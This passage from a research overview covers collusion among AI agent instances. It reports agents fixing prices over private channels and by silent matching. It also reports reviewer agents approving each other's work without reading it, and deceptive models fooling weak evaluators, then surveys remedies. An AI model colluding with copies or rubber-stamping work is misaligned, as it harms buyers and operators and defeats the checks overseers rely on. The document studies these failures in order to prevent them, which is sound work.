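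This changes which credit rule is best in the example with options worth 1 and 0.5. The table gives the probability p of choosing the better option when the instances cannot agree on separate roles.

| Rule | Nash equilibrium: p | Nash equilibrium: coverage | Exact copies: p | Exact copies: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.167 |
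| Sole finder | 2/3 | 1.167 | 1/2 | 1.125 |

Under equal split, joint credit equals coverage, so copies that reason this way choose the probabilities that are best for the operator. Under the sole-finder rule, the same reasoning produces mild collusion without communication, and the copies achieve slightly less coverage than self-interested instances would. Choosing each option half the time makes collisions less likely, which raises each copy's average credit from 0.333 to 0.375, but it leaves the better option uncovered more often.

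People disagree about whether anyone should reason this way. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence about what a copy will do, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. Kundu and colleagues present their equilibrium mainly to describe how models behave.

#### Experiments with similarity scores

The theory was tested on nine models using a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 3 and the other got nothing. With these payoffs, the theory predicts cooperation once b exceeds 1/2. The prompt told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100%.

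Six of the models always betrayed at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o betrayed essentially every time.

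Cooperation was much weaker with three players. Of the five models tested, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. If a player has a similarity of 50% with each of the other two, the chance that both will match its choice is only 25%. The theoretical guarantee also weakens as teams grow. A team of n similar instances falls short of its best shared strategy by at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible rewards. At b = 0.99, that limit is 1% for two instances but 63% for 100, so it guarantees little for a large team unless the copies are exact.

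The experiment used only ten samples per condition and gave models a score instead of pairing them with real copies. The Gemini and Claude models also trusted the score too much, cooperating even when the prompt said it came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could use such signals to collude against users.

Other evidence suggests that copies don't cooperate reliably. They often fail to choose different tasks, and they all betrayed each other in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma. Copies are therefore probably better at collusion that requires the same action from everyone, such as approving all work, than at schemes that need separate roles.

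### An experiment with prices

Anthropic tested collusion in a pricing game with three to eight agents. All the agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In such a game, sellers normally undercut each other until little profit remains. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

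In the first round, one agent told the others it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". An instance that proposed splitting a list of bugs this way would be doing what the operator wants. Dividing a market takes the same skill as dividing labor, but it is harmful because the sellers' joint profit comes at the buyers' expense. Training instances to divide work could therefore also make them better at dividing markets, though nobody appears to have tested this.

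Anthropic's account does not give the number of runs or how far prices rose above the competitive level. Matching prices are weak evidence of a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts them, and prices alone cannot show whether they would do so. The explicit agreements in the private channel are stronger evidence of intent than the silent price matching.

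Keppo, Li and colleagues measured price increases in a similar game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Their agents were based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and could not send messages. Two agents with long planning horizons charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five only 3%. Silent collusion may therefore be hard to sustain in large groups, but these results don't apply to agents with a private channel.

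### Changing the incentives

#### Paying for verified results

The operator can make credit depend on something the instances cannot decide among themselves. Gao and colleagues propose comparing a random sample of reviews with a trusted verdict and giving a constant reward for the rest. Suppose careful reading raises the chance of matching the trusted verdict from 50% to 90%, the effort is equivalent to losing 1 point, and a match earns 50 points. Careful reading is then worthwhile if the operator checks more than 5% of reviews, whatever the other reviewers do. Gao and colleagues prove that this simpler method needs fewer trusted checks than combining checks with any of the peer-comparison rules they examined. Trusted verdicts are easy to obtain when a test can reproduce a bug, but hard to obtain when a hypothesis needs a laboratory.

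Penalizing reviewers only for approving faulty work is less reliable. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability p, rejecting unread work pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, because agents that are better at their tasks have more incentive to approve each other's work unread.

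Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that depended on whether the reviewer had the full log. Accepting work without the log earned −1 whether or not the work was correct, and rejecting it earned 0. With the log, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Mutual approval fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. Maintaining that success required a separate reward for the tasks. After four rounds of training, a version without it solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. The operator also needs an automatic way to confirm that the log arrived. When the log cannot get through, a reviewer that follows the rule rejects much correct work.

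#### Outside evaluators

An evaluator that isn't rewarded for the team's success, like the separate instance that had the final say in Anthropic's search for security flaws, has less incentive to approve bad work. But this design requires another evaluation for every result, and an evaluator with the same weights may make the same mistakes as the team.

Hiding who wrote each answer can also help. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 agents score each other's answers. On a test of truthfulness, their scores for each other tracked accuracy better than their scores for themselves, but the scores changed when agents could see who wrote an answer.

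A weak evaluator costs less but is easier to fool. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that a model judging answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. They instead rewarded each answer for how much it helped a separate model predict the other participants' answers. With this reward, an evaluator with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model previously trained to deceive. Their theory shows that no participant gains by lying while the others are honest. But it assumes that each participant has only one piece of information to report, so it does not rule out reviewers coordinating on a superficial feature such as length.

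#### Mixed models

Using different models as reviewers makes a shared bias less likely, but it does not reliably stop collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested three commercial models in a version of the mutual-approval game. Once a pair had begun approving each other's work without reading it, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy of a different model. When the reward for approval stayed in place, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The replacements always rejected work at first, then learned to approve it from the same feedback their predecessors had received.

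Differences in size may not help either. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level because the large model led and the small one followed. Giving one agent less market data cut the gap to 7%, but a reviewer with less information would also be a worse reviewer. Different models can also share a bias. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language model reviewers scored papers written by language models higher than human-written papers on the same topic.

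#### Penalties and rewards for defecting

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to lower prices among agents running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging agents for the expected damages of collusion brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that set random prices lowered them further. In a research team, an equivalent of the random seller would be an instance that ignores the others' agreements, but the operator would lose some of that instance's useful work.

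Penalties may work less well once collusion has become a habit. In Cahyono's game, a 10-point penalty for each unread approval had no significant effect. When a message explained the penalty, mutual approval fell to 19% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stopping the reward and telling the agents left mutual approval at 56%, 100% and 97%, respectively.

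*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes paying agents to report collusion secretly, but acknowledges that this may fail if agents are irrational or can coordinate elsewhere. Exact copies pose another problem because they inform together or not at all, whereas a reward for informing normally works because each colluder fears that another will inform first. If copies reason as the similarity-based equilibrium describes, the reward must be large enough that they all do better by informing than by continuing to collude, and the operator may have to pay every copy.

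In Cahyono's game, the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memories intact was to make the rule possible to follow by letting agents exchange complete logs. Agents that had been colluding then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This remedy uses more tokens because every reviewer has to read the whole log.
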